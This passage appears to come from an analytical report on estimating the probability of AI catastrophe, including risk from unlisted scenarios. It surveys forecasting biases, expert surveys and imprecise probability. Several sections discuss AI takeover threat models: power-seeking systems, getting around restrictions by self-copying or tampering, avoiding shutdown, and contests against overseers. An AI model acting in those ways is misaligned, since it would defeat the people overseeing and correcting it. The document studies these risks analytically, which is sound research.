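In 2026, work with the AI model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map. The counterexample, which mathematicians had missed, showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that people can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

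The conjecture had stood for a long time even though it had a counterexample that was easy to check. Experts' failed search for routes to catastrophe is likewise weak evidence that none exist, if the routes are of a kind that AI can find and people can't.

The case isn't much evidence about w, though. Mathematics has fixed rules, like chess, and there is no opponent to respond. A counterexample also needs no laboratory, so only the first of Nielsen's barriers applies. A contest against defenders who notice an attack and respond would be better evidence.

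### The demand for a detailed scenario

Many people won't take the danger seriously until someone describes how it would happen. Nielsen recalls an AI investor complaining that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen thinks the frustration is understandable, but says a good description is hard to supply for three reasons, which he calls *persuasion paradoxes*.

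- A sufficiently detailed route to extinction is also a set of instructions. Someone who published a cheap, reliable recipe for an antimatter bomb would prove that the danger was real by creating it.
- A sufficiently strong argument would lead people to prevent the catastrophe. If someone in about 1940 had shown convincingly that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, people would have been much less likely to build them.
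- If people can describe a route in detail, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The routes that only a superintelligence could find are therefore missing from every human description.

Nielsen says that these obstacles exist whether the danger is real or "total baloney", and that they make it hard to argue well for either side. In Bayesian terms, the lack of a convincing scenario is weak evidence against the danger, because there would probably be none in either case. Suppose there is a 95% chance that nobody will have published a convincing scenario if the danger is real, and a 99% chance if it isn't. Someone with a 5% credence in the danger should then lower it only to 4.8% after finding no such scenario.

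A critic can object that this protects the claim from being tested. Someone who believes a secret group controls the weather can also say its members are too clever to leave traces, so no lack of evidence will count against the belief. Nielsen accepts that demanding a detailed argument is reasonable. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials would split and how this could lead to an explosion, rather than asking him to trust a physicist's intuition.

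The paradoxes are also only a partial excuse for leaving the route unspecified. Even if a recipe is too dangerous to publish, a few trusted experts can examine it in secret. The second paradox makes a forecast of catastrophe hard to check if people respond to it, but they can still check the reasoning behind a claim about what would happen if nobody acted. And people can describe some routes that no human team could carry out, such as breaking into a million computer networks at once and adapting to each defender's response.

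So the objection succeeds against someone who treats the lack of a scenario as evidence of danger, or who refuses every other test. But researchers can test both s and w in part without a complete scenario. They can investigate whether training produces systems that seek power, and they can run contests between AI systems and less capable overseers, giving the overseers various advantages, to see how often the more capable side wins. The results would be a little like Elo ratings, although researchers would still have to extrapolate them to systems far more capable than any tested.

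In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whoever directs it. Even an obedient system could help a doomsday cult develop a weapon. The product s × w leaves out that danger, so the assessor would have to estimate it separately.

### Why a solvable model may tell us little

Experiments with highly capable systems could be dangerous, so a mathematical model would be a safer way to test the argument. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would have to contain. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, and they take no position on whether it is true.

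The paper illustrates its method with a rocket. Alice points it at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle their disagreement, however precisely they can solve it. A useful model can be inaccurate in many ways, but it has to include the thing they are arguing about.

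The argument for extinction says that people can't specify their values perfectly, that nearly anything in the world could serve as a resource, that people depend on the environment a powerful system would disrupt, and that such a system could get around any restriction placed on it. From this, Kovarik and colleagues derive several conditions for an informative model:

- It can't treat concepts such as "human" and "harm" as basic. A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying values.
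- The AI system must be able to modify or dismantle almost any part of its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent the extinction of humanity.
- The system must have at least one way around restrictions, such as acting through other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or exploiting something its designers didn't know about.

The modellers must also have tried to represent the real phenomenon with reasonable accuracy. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of chess, which is a good model of the game of chess but a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms. By this standard, a match against Stockfish isn't a model of a conflict with AI, though it does show that someone can predict a result without predicting the moves.

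To prove anything about such a model, experts would also need to find its best strategies and show that they are the best. They can do this for simple decision problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world. Each of the other conditions makes a model harder to solve, so the models people can solve will tend to leave out what the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI could be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

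This weakens the evidence from simple models, both those in which everything turns out well and those in which everyone dies. But the conditions come from one argument about systems that can optimise without limit, which may never exist. Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers could split the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model. Alice and Bob, for example, could learn a lot by measuring the Moon's speed, even if they couldn't calculate the whole flight.

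### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Without a model to calculate from, a forecaster can split the outcome into broad steps and judge how likely each one is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for catastrophes before 2070. Each credence in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Credence |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
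| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

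The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's fifth step covers routes that nobody has described, because he doesn't say how AI systems would take over. His estimate has much the same form as s × w. The first four steps multiply to 13.5%, the probability that AI systems seek power in seriously harmful ways. The last two multiply to 38%, the probability that this ends in catastrophe.

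He calls the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, people might build the systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases, which is a fifth to two-fifths of the probability he gives to cases that satisfy all his premises. He calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled". It doesn't cover catastrophes without power-seeking AI, such as those caused by people misusing obedient systems.

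*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates an 11.7% chance of existential catastrophe if people develop human-level AI by 2070. Slightly more than half of this risk comes from catastrophes in which people don't lose control of an AI system, such as a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that AI makes more likely. The essay sorts AI catastrophes by four questions: whether competition is intense, whether AI improves quickly, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. Each question has two answers, so there are sixteen categories, which together cover every possible AI catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of.

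That is an advantage over a list of scenarios. But the sixteen categories only divide up a total of 26% for all AI catastrophes, including recoverable ones. That total came from public forecasts and an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. If the forecasters overlooked some kind of danger, dividing up their total wouldn't correct for that.

### Listing the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI and treat destruction as what happens if all four fail:

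- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare this to a series of up to four coin tosses, each with its own bias. Humanity survives as soon as one coin lands heads and is destroyed only if all four land tails. If fᵢ is the chance that the i-th way fails once the earlier ones have failed, then:

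P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

If each way of surviving has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. A pessimist who puts each chance of failure at 90% gets 66%, and a strong optimist who puts it at 10% gets 0.01%. The pessimist's estimate of destruction is therefore 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each way's chance of failing differ by only a factor of nine.

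Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. If you give the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us, you can keep the risk of destruction below 5% only by giving alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working if extremely powerful AI arrives. They think each way of surviving faces difficulties that make very high confidence unreasonable. A worldwide ban, for example, would have to hold even though each country would gain by breaking it. Oversight would have to keep working for a very long time, because small risks add up and each new capability may get ahead of existing safeguards. These figures cover the next few thousand years, so the figure for this century should be lower.

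They argue that AI systems will come into conflict with people because companies and governments will build them to serve some people at the expense of others. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that this does not show alignment to be unlikely. Nation-states also favour some people over others and come into conflict, Svarc points out, but this alone is little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. To make that case, someone would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of a particular kind of leader.

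Cappelen and colleagues also rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Svarc accepts this but says it doesn't establish how much power an AI system would seek, or what it would give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that getting more is always best for him. The argument requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI system would do best by seeking power even if that destroyed humanity.

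Nielsen's paradoxes answer part of this reply. A critic can't reasonably expect a public recipe for human extinction, or a description of a plan that only a superintelligence could devise. But Svarc's second point is about motives, and explaining why an AI system would value power so highly doesn't require revealing a dangerous plan. The point shows that the chess argument can't replace an argument for hostility. It also affects the risk estimate, because if each way of surviving has a 50% chance, raising the chance of alignment to 90% cuts the risk from 6.25% to 1.25%.

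### The ways to survive that nobody has listed

Svarc notes that negating any survival story turns it into a "doom story". Carlsmith does much the same in an appendix, rewriting his six steps as six ways of being fine and getting a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The arithmetic is the same in both directions. Apart from any bias that comes from splitting an estimate into steps, the two versions differ only in the effect of leaving something out.

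An assessor who adds up the probabilities of the routes to catastrophe she has listed gets a lower bound on the risk, because any route she missed would add to it. If she instead lists ways to survive and multiplies the probabilities that each fails, she gets an upper bound, because any way she missed would reduce the risk. Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. But a sceptic can reply that the list of ways to survive is incomplete, which is the same objection that someone worried about unlisted dangers makes to a list of routes to catastrophe.

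History also supports her. Nielsen credits urbanisation, birth control and better food production with removing most of the danger from overpopulation. He says that people often solve such problems in ways that very few anticipated, and warns against confusing "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". Anyone who treats past failures of foresight as a reason to expect unlisted dangers has the same reason to expect unlisted solutions.

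Cappelen and colleagues consider some odd cases, such as aliens intervening, or hostile AI systems holding one another in a stalemate. They count both as unusual forms of oversight. This makes the list more complete, but at the price of making "oversight" harder to estimate, since it now includes things nobody is planning or could plan. They also suggest adding a category for other survival stories and leave the calculation to the reader. If y is the chance that some unlisted way works once the four listed ones have failed, then:

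P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × (1 − y)

| Chance that each listed way works | y = 0% | y = 50% | y = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 66% | 33% | 6.6% |

In the middle row, y would have to exceed 98.4% to bring the risk below 0.1%. That is a lot to expect from unknown sources of rescue when extremely powerful systems already exist, their goals don't protect us and oversight has failed. Cappelen and colleagues are therefore right that the extra category doesn't justify strong optimism. But even a y of 50% would bring the risk in the middle row below the 5% that they consider a reasonable minimum.

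Together, the two kinds of list limit u from both sides. The assessor would first have to redo the survival estimates for this century and for catastrophe in the sense used here. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their personal lives, which could be permanent disempowerment. Suppose she then gives each way of surviving a 50% chance. Her total lies between the 4% she has listed and 6.25%, so u is at most 2.25%. If she gives each a 10% chance, u could be as high as about 62%. If she gives each a 90% chance, her upper limit of 0.01% is below her lower limit of 4%, so she has to change one of her lists before she can estimate u.

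## How describing scenarios changes the numbers people give

The limits on u from the two lists are only as reliable as the credences that go into them. Psychologists have found that people's credences shift when somebody rewrites a list, even if both versions cover the same events. This affects both the assessor's own figures and surveys in which experts give a single probability of AI catastrophe.

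### Why a car won't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed why a car might not start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism, and the seventh was "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

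College students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting, ignition and mischief branches together. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there.

| Who judged | Branches left out | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
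| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The "correct" share is the share that people assigned to the same causes when they saw the full tree. Nobody compared the answers with repair records, so the experiment shows that the two groups disagree but not which is closer to the truth.

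The mechanics had an average of fifteen years' experience and knew that ignition systems fail, yet they gave the missing causes only about half the probability they should have. An assessor who considers her four routes to catastrophe and then guesses at "everything else" is in a similar position, except that nobody knows about some of what she has left out. If people underrate causes they know about, they probably underrate unknown ones too, though experiments with cars can't show by how much.

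Researchers later found the same effect among hospitality managers who judged why restaurants fail. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three explanations for it. People may fail to think of the missing causes, file them under one of the remaining branches, or assume that a credible tree would include everything important. The first explanation accounted for most of the effect, the second added to it, and the third explained none of it.

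The second explanation matters for u. Someone whose tree has no ignition branch might count a worn spark plug as an engine problem. Similarly, an assessor who hasn't listed a "competition" route might count an accident caused by a race between companies as misalignment. Her u would then be too small, but her total could still be right.

### The formula behind the effect

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than its alternative B is:

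P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

A more detailed description can have more support than a brief one, even when both pick out the same event. If A is "death from natural causes" and its parts are heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, then:

s(A) ≤ s(heart disease) + s(cancer) + s(other natural causes)

Tversky and Koehler call this kind of division *unpacking*. When they asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, the average answer was 58%. Students who judged the parts separately gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% for the whole category, while the parts added up to 53%.

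More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so unpacking brought the first estimate closer to the truth and took the second further away. Listing more AI scenarios will likewise tend to raise the total, but won't necessarily make it more accurate.

Suppose the support for "AI catastrophe by a route not on my list" is 4 and the support for all other outcomes is 96, so u is 4%. If a colleague mentions two kinds of unlisted route and the support for the first description grows to 6, u rises to 6/102, or 5.9%. If the colleague instead describes several ways for things to go well and the support for the other outcomes grows to 144, u falls to 4/148, or 2.7%. Both changes can happen without the colleague giving any new information about AI.

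Doctors' estimates also change when more possibilities are listed. Some physicians read about a young woman with abdominal pain and divided their credence between two diagnoses and "none of the above", giving "none of the above" 50%. Others read the same case with three more diagnoses listed, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

Unpacking a category into examples doesn't always raise people's estimates. In 2004 Steven Sloman, Yuval Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples made no difference, and that listing unusual ones lowered the estimate. People may have taken the unusual examples as a sign of what the question was about. So reading a few outlandish stories about AI catastrophe could lead someone to give the whole category less credence than if they had read none.

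### When detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a condition to a scenario can't make it more probable. People sometimes judge that it does, a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

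Every future that fits the second question also fits the first, so the second figure should have been lower. The invasion gives a reason for the break, and people find a story easier to believe when it includes a reason.

A late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts produced a similar pattern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes how the survey framed its questions, reports that half of those who answered gave at least 5% to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A narrower question asked about the same outcome caused by people's "inability to control" advanced AI systems, a phrase that suggests a story more readily than the broader question's "future AI advances". The median answer was 10%, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome.

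People also give memorable dangers too much weight when they aren't being told a story. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often various causes of death occur. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about fifteen times as many. They also tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones.

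These errors can be reduced. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin reported in 2010 that fewer people commit the conjunction fallacy when they are paid a small amount for a correct answer, and far fewer when they can discuss the question in groups of three. A forecaster who has spent weeks on a question should be less prone to such errors than someone filling in a form.

The assessor probably assigns too much probability to the four routes she has written out, because the descriptions are vivid, and reserves too little for the rest because she has not described them. Since these errors work in opposite directions, her total could be too high or too low.

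### What happens when an argument has many steps

Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps, as Carlsmith's six-step estimate of about 5% does. Critics say that people are reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 100%, which makes the product too low. Suppose each of six steps should get 95%, given the ones before it. The product is then about 74%, but someone who gives each step 85% gets about 38%.

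Support theory offers a second reason to expect low results when people multiply the probabilities they give each step. As Carlsmith's appendix showed, catastrophe can be avoided at any of the six steps leading to it. Listing the steps therefore spells out ways to avoid it, which tends to lower the probability people give to catastrophe.

Dividing a conclusion into steps and multiplying their probabilities can push down the estimate for either catastrophe or safety, though an estimate with many steps isn't necessarily too low. If an assessor listed what humanity would need to be safe, such as building trustworthy systems, agreeing on rules and enforcing them indefinitely, the product would make safety look unlikely. The assessor can check for this problem by estimating the probabilities of catastrophe and safety separately, each in steps. If the two results sum to well under 100%, the division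 into steps has lowered at least one of them.

### A 250-fold disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether people would agree about AI if they discussed it for long enough. In its 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, wrote out their reasons and argued online, with cash prizes for the most useful explanations. In one exchange, an expert cited Toby Ord's figures, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one random philosopher. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the results. The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

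*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up study in April and May 2023 that recruited people because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned specialists whom people in the effective altruism movement had recommended. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group.

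The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

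By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, but they disagreed about what kind of argument should change a forecast. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics doubted that such reasoning helps predict the future, and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They said they would respond to demonstrations. If independent testers found by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. They thought there was only about a 1% chance of that finding.

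Rosenberg and colleagues expected this test to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, even though it was among the best the project found.

The fault-tree experiments might suggest that sceptics give low numbers because they haven't seen enough scenarios. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some evidence for this. Among 111 AI experts, the least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources. But people who find a worry silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary, and only about one in ten of those invited took part. The institute's sceptics had 80 hours to consider scenarios they had missed, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage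 points.

A difference over timing and definitions explains more of the disagreement. The institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. That definition excludes a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of AI systems, which this report counts as a catastrophe. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

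### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When it asked the same people again after showing them eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million.

That is a drop by a factor of 600,000, far larger than the gap between sceptics and concerned specialists, even though the participants had learned nothing about AI. Karger suspects that many people don't distinguish between 2% and one in 300,000 when they mean that something is unlikely. The second answer isn't reliable either. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained.

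An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but nobody had tried the experiment on either group when Karger gave the interview. The problem is especially serious for u, because the threshold of 0.1% lies in the range where the public's answers depended mostly on the examples they had just seen.

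### Has anyone asked about causes not on the list?

Most recent surveys ask for a single total or for the probability of named events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the median was 15% with rapid progress. These questions separate AI from other causes, but don't separate AI scenarios people have described from those they haven't.

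In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered all causes together, and most of the attendees work on such risks because they already think the danger is serious. A panel in late 2025 rated each risk separately, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers.

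Another format has no catch-all, so a future unlike any of the descriptions would be assigned to the nearest one. The institute asked its expert panel which of several descriptions would best match the state of AI in 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed its report after readers objected that the answers weren't probabilities. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" description.

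The most direct evidence comes from an older survey. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide their credence among five well-known scenarios and "other scenarios". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios". Most of the other scenarios that respondents described had never appeared in public.

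In the same survey, 69% of respondents had, since entering the field, lowered their credence in the best-known scenario, in which one hostile system quickly takes over the world. Nearly all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years, so people may lower their credence in a familiar scenario as the list of alternatives grows.

If the assessor uses the 20% as the unlisted share of total risk, her 4% covers the other four-fifths and u is 1%. If the researchers gave "other scenarios" half the share it deserved, as the mechanics did with their missing branches, the true share is 40% and u is about 2.7%. Both figures are rough. The five scenarios were broader than her step-by-step routes, so they would have included some of what she calls unlisted. But "other scenarios" included some that a respondent could describe and she might have listed.

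The 20% is also only a share of the total, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether u is negligible. A 20% share of the sceptics' 0.12% total gives a u of 0.024%, well below the 0.1% threshold, while the same share of the concerned group's 20% total gives 4%. The total must be at least 0.5% for u to reach the threshold.

### What a stated probability includes

If a survey asks for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, the assessor shouldn't add her own 3% for unlisted routes, because a respondent who took the question literally has already included them. The experiments suggest that many respondents give unlisted routes too little probability, but the answer may also be too high for other reasons, such as a vivid scenario or a habit of saying "2%" to mean "very unlikely". The assessor has to add u only to an estimate that somebody made by adding up the probabilities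 of named scenarios.

A forecaster can't find the probability of unspecified scenarios by subtracting one survey's answers for named scenarios from another survey's total. In the causes-of-death experiment, students gave 58% for all natural causes, 22% for heart disease and 18% for cancer. Subtraction leaves 18% for other natural causes, but students who were asked about those directly gave 33%. If people overrate the named scenarios enough, the result of the subtraction could even be negative.

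A survey could ask the same people for both figures. It would show them a list of routes, define a catastrophe, and then ask:

- What is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century, by any route at all?
- How much of that probability belongs to each listed route, and how much to routes that aren't on the list or that depend on a step it leaves out?
- What is the probability that an unlisted development decides how humanity fares with AI, whether the result is good or bad?

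The unlisted part of the second answer is u, the third answer is q, and r can be calculated from u and q. A respondent whose q is lower than her u would know she had made a mistake. Asking how many times in 1,000 each thing would happen might also help, since Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by less when they judge frequencies.

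The survey could test for the fault-tree effect by giving half the respondents a shorter list of routes. Suppose respondents with the full list give 1% to organisational failure and competition combined, and 3% to unlisted routes. Respondents whose list omits those two routes should then give 4% to unlisted routes. If they give only 3.3%, they have added just 0.3 of the missing 1 percentage point, and the 3% from the full-list group is probably too low as well.

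## Using a range of probabilities instead of one number

A survey that asks for q and r assumes that each respondent has a single number for each. But the assessor may have no good reason to prefer a q of 20% to one of 35%, even though she can rule out some other values as unreasonable. Many philosophers and statisticians think she shouldn't have to choose. They would describe her opinion with *imprecise probability*, which uses a set or interval of probabilities instead of a single one.

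### A committee of credences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the idea with an imaginary committee. Each member has precise credences that obey the rules of probability, and together the members hold every opinion that the evidence leaves open. Philosophers call this collection of opinions a *credal set*. The lowest credence any member gives a claim is its *lower probability*, and the highest is its *upper probability*. If the lower probability of rain is 20%, the upper probability of no rain is 80%, because the member least confident of rain is the most confident of no rain.

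When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates each probability distribution in the credal set separately, and the results form the new set. Wenmackers and Romeijn used such a set for the catch-all hypothesis when they left its prior unspecified.

The philosopher James Joyce defends credal sets by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose you have seen a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and you know nothing about a second coin, which may be biased. An ordinary Bayesian might give heads 50% in both cases. Joyce would give heads 50% for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second, because you have evidence only about the first.

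*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against using ranges, but it contains one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics about such people and no obvious symmetry to rely on, so a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest than a single number such as 54%.

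The statistician Peter Walley also developed a way to interpret ranges as betting prices. The lower probability sets the most you would pay for a ticket that pays out if an event happens, and the upper probability sets the least you would sell it for. If a ticket pays $100 when the next object is toothpaste, someone with Elga's range would buy it for up to $10 and sell it for $80 or more. At prices in between, she could reasonably do neither.

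### The range for u

Suppose the assessor decides that the evidence allows any q from 5% to 60% and any r from 0.1% to 30%. If every combination is possible, the extremes are:

lowest u = 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.005%

highest u = 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%

With the 4% from her listed routes, her total runs from about 4% to 22%.

The most optimistic member of her committee puts u at a twentieth of the 0.1% threshold, and the most pessimistic puts it at 180 times the threshold. If this range fairly represents the evidence, nobody is justified in calling u large, or in calling it negligible, which would mean dismissing most of the committee without a reason. A stronger conclusion would need an argument that rules out some values of q or r.

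Showing that u is negligible would take a much stronger argument than showing that it isn't. Even with q at 60%, the upper end of r would have to fall from 30% to below 0.17% for u to be under the threshold for every member. But if the record of failed foresight justifies a q of at least 30%, as seems reasonable, raising the lower end of r from 0.1% to 0.34% would put u above the threshold for every member.

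The extremes also assume that some member combines the highest q with the highest r, which may be wrong. A broad definition of "unlisted" raises q by including many harmless surprises, which lower r. If a committee had only two members, one with a q of 60% and an r of 0.1% and the other with a q of 5% and an r of 30%, its range for u would be 0.06% to 1.5%. But if the capability of AI systems makes them both surprising and dangerous, high values of q and r belong together and the upper end stays at 18%. The assessor should therefore record which pairs she considers reasonable, since two separate ranges don't contain that information.

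### Ranges that never narrow

A range that starts at 0 to 100% can stay there despite new evidence, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. Suppose someone has no idea which of two hypotheses is true, so their range for the first is 0 to 100%. They then find evidence that is four times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. A starting probability of 50% rises to 80%, but one of 2.7% rises to only 10%. Every probability between 0 and 100% can be reached from some starting point in the range, so the range stays the same.

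Joyce accepts that someone who starts with a range of 0 to 100% for a coin landing heads can't narrow it by watching tosses. In his view, someone who really knows nothing about the coin's bias doesn't know how tosses should change her mind either. Walley wasn't troubled by this result either, and pointed out that people can learn if they start with a range nearly as wide. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is much more general. If a credal set must include every credence compatible with the evidence, then a person with no evidence has to start with a range of 0 to 100% for almost every claim, and she will never learn much about anything.

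Vallinder also proves that cutting off the ends of the range doesn't solve the problem. A formula in Bradley (2022), *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, helps to show why. Let γ be a committee member's starting credence in heads, and let λ be the number of tosses that this opinion is worth. After h heads in n tosses, the member's credence that the next toss will be heads is:

(λγ + h) / (λ + n)

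Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A committee member who started at 90% drops to 50.4% if their λ is 10, but stays at about 90% if it is a million. If the committee includes members this stubborn at both ends of a 10% to 90% range, the range barely narrows. If λ is at most 10 for every member, even a starting range of 0 to 100% narrows to between 49.5% and 50.5%. Bradley concludes that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

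The solution depends on excluding the members of the credal set that respond too slowly to evidence, and Vallinder points out that the evidence alone doesn't determine which ones to exclude. Someone has to judge how fast a reasonable person would learn. Making that judgement is sensible, but it weakens the claim that a credal set avoids the arbitrary choices of an ordinary prior.

The assessor's range for q isn't stuck in this way, but it may not narrow much. Suppose she observes something ten times as likely if an unlisted development will decide the outcome as if one won't. Her range of 5% to 60% becomes 34% to 94%, so every probability in it rises but the range gets slightly wider. The evidence multiplies all the odds by ten, so the highest odds remain 28.5 times the lowest. The percentages come close together only when the evidence is strong enough to push them all towards 0% or all towards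 100%.

### Evidence that widens a range

That calculation assumed the members agree about what the evidence means. When they don't, learning something can turn a precise credence into a wide range, which philosophers call *dilation*.

Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a claim about which you know nothing. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and before you look, your credence in heads is 50%. You then see that the coin landed with the claim facing up. That side is heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads should now equal your credence in the claim, which ranges from 0 to 100%. Your credence in heads would also have changed to that range if the denial had landed facing up.

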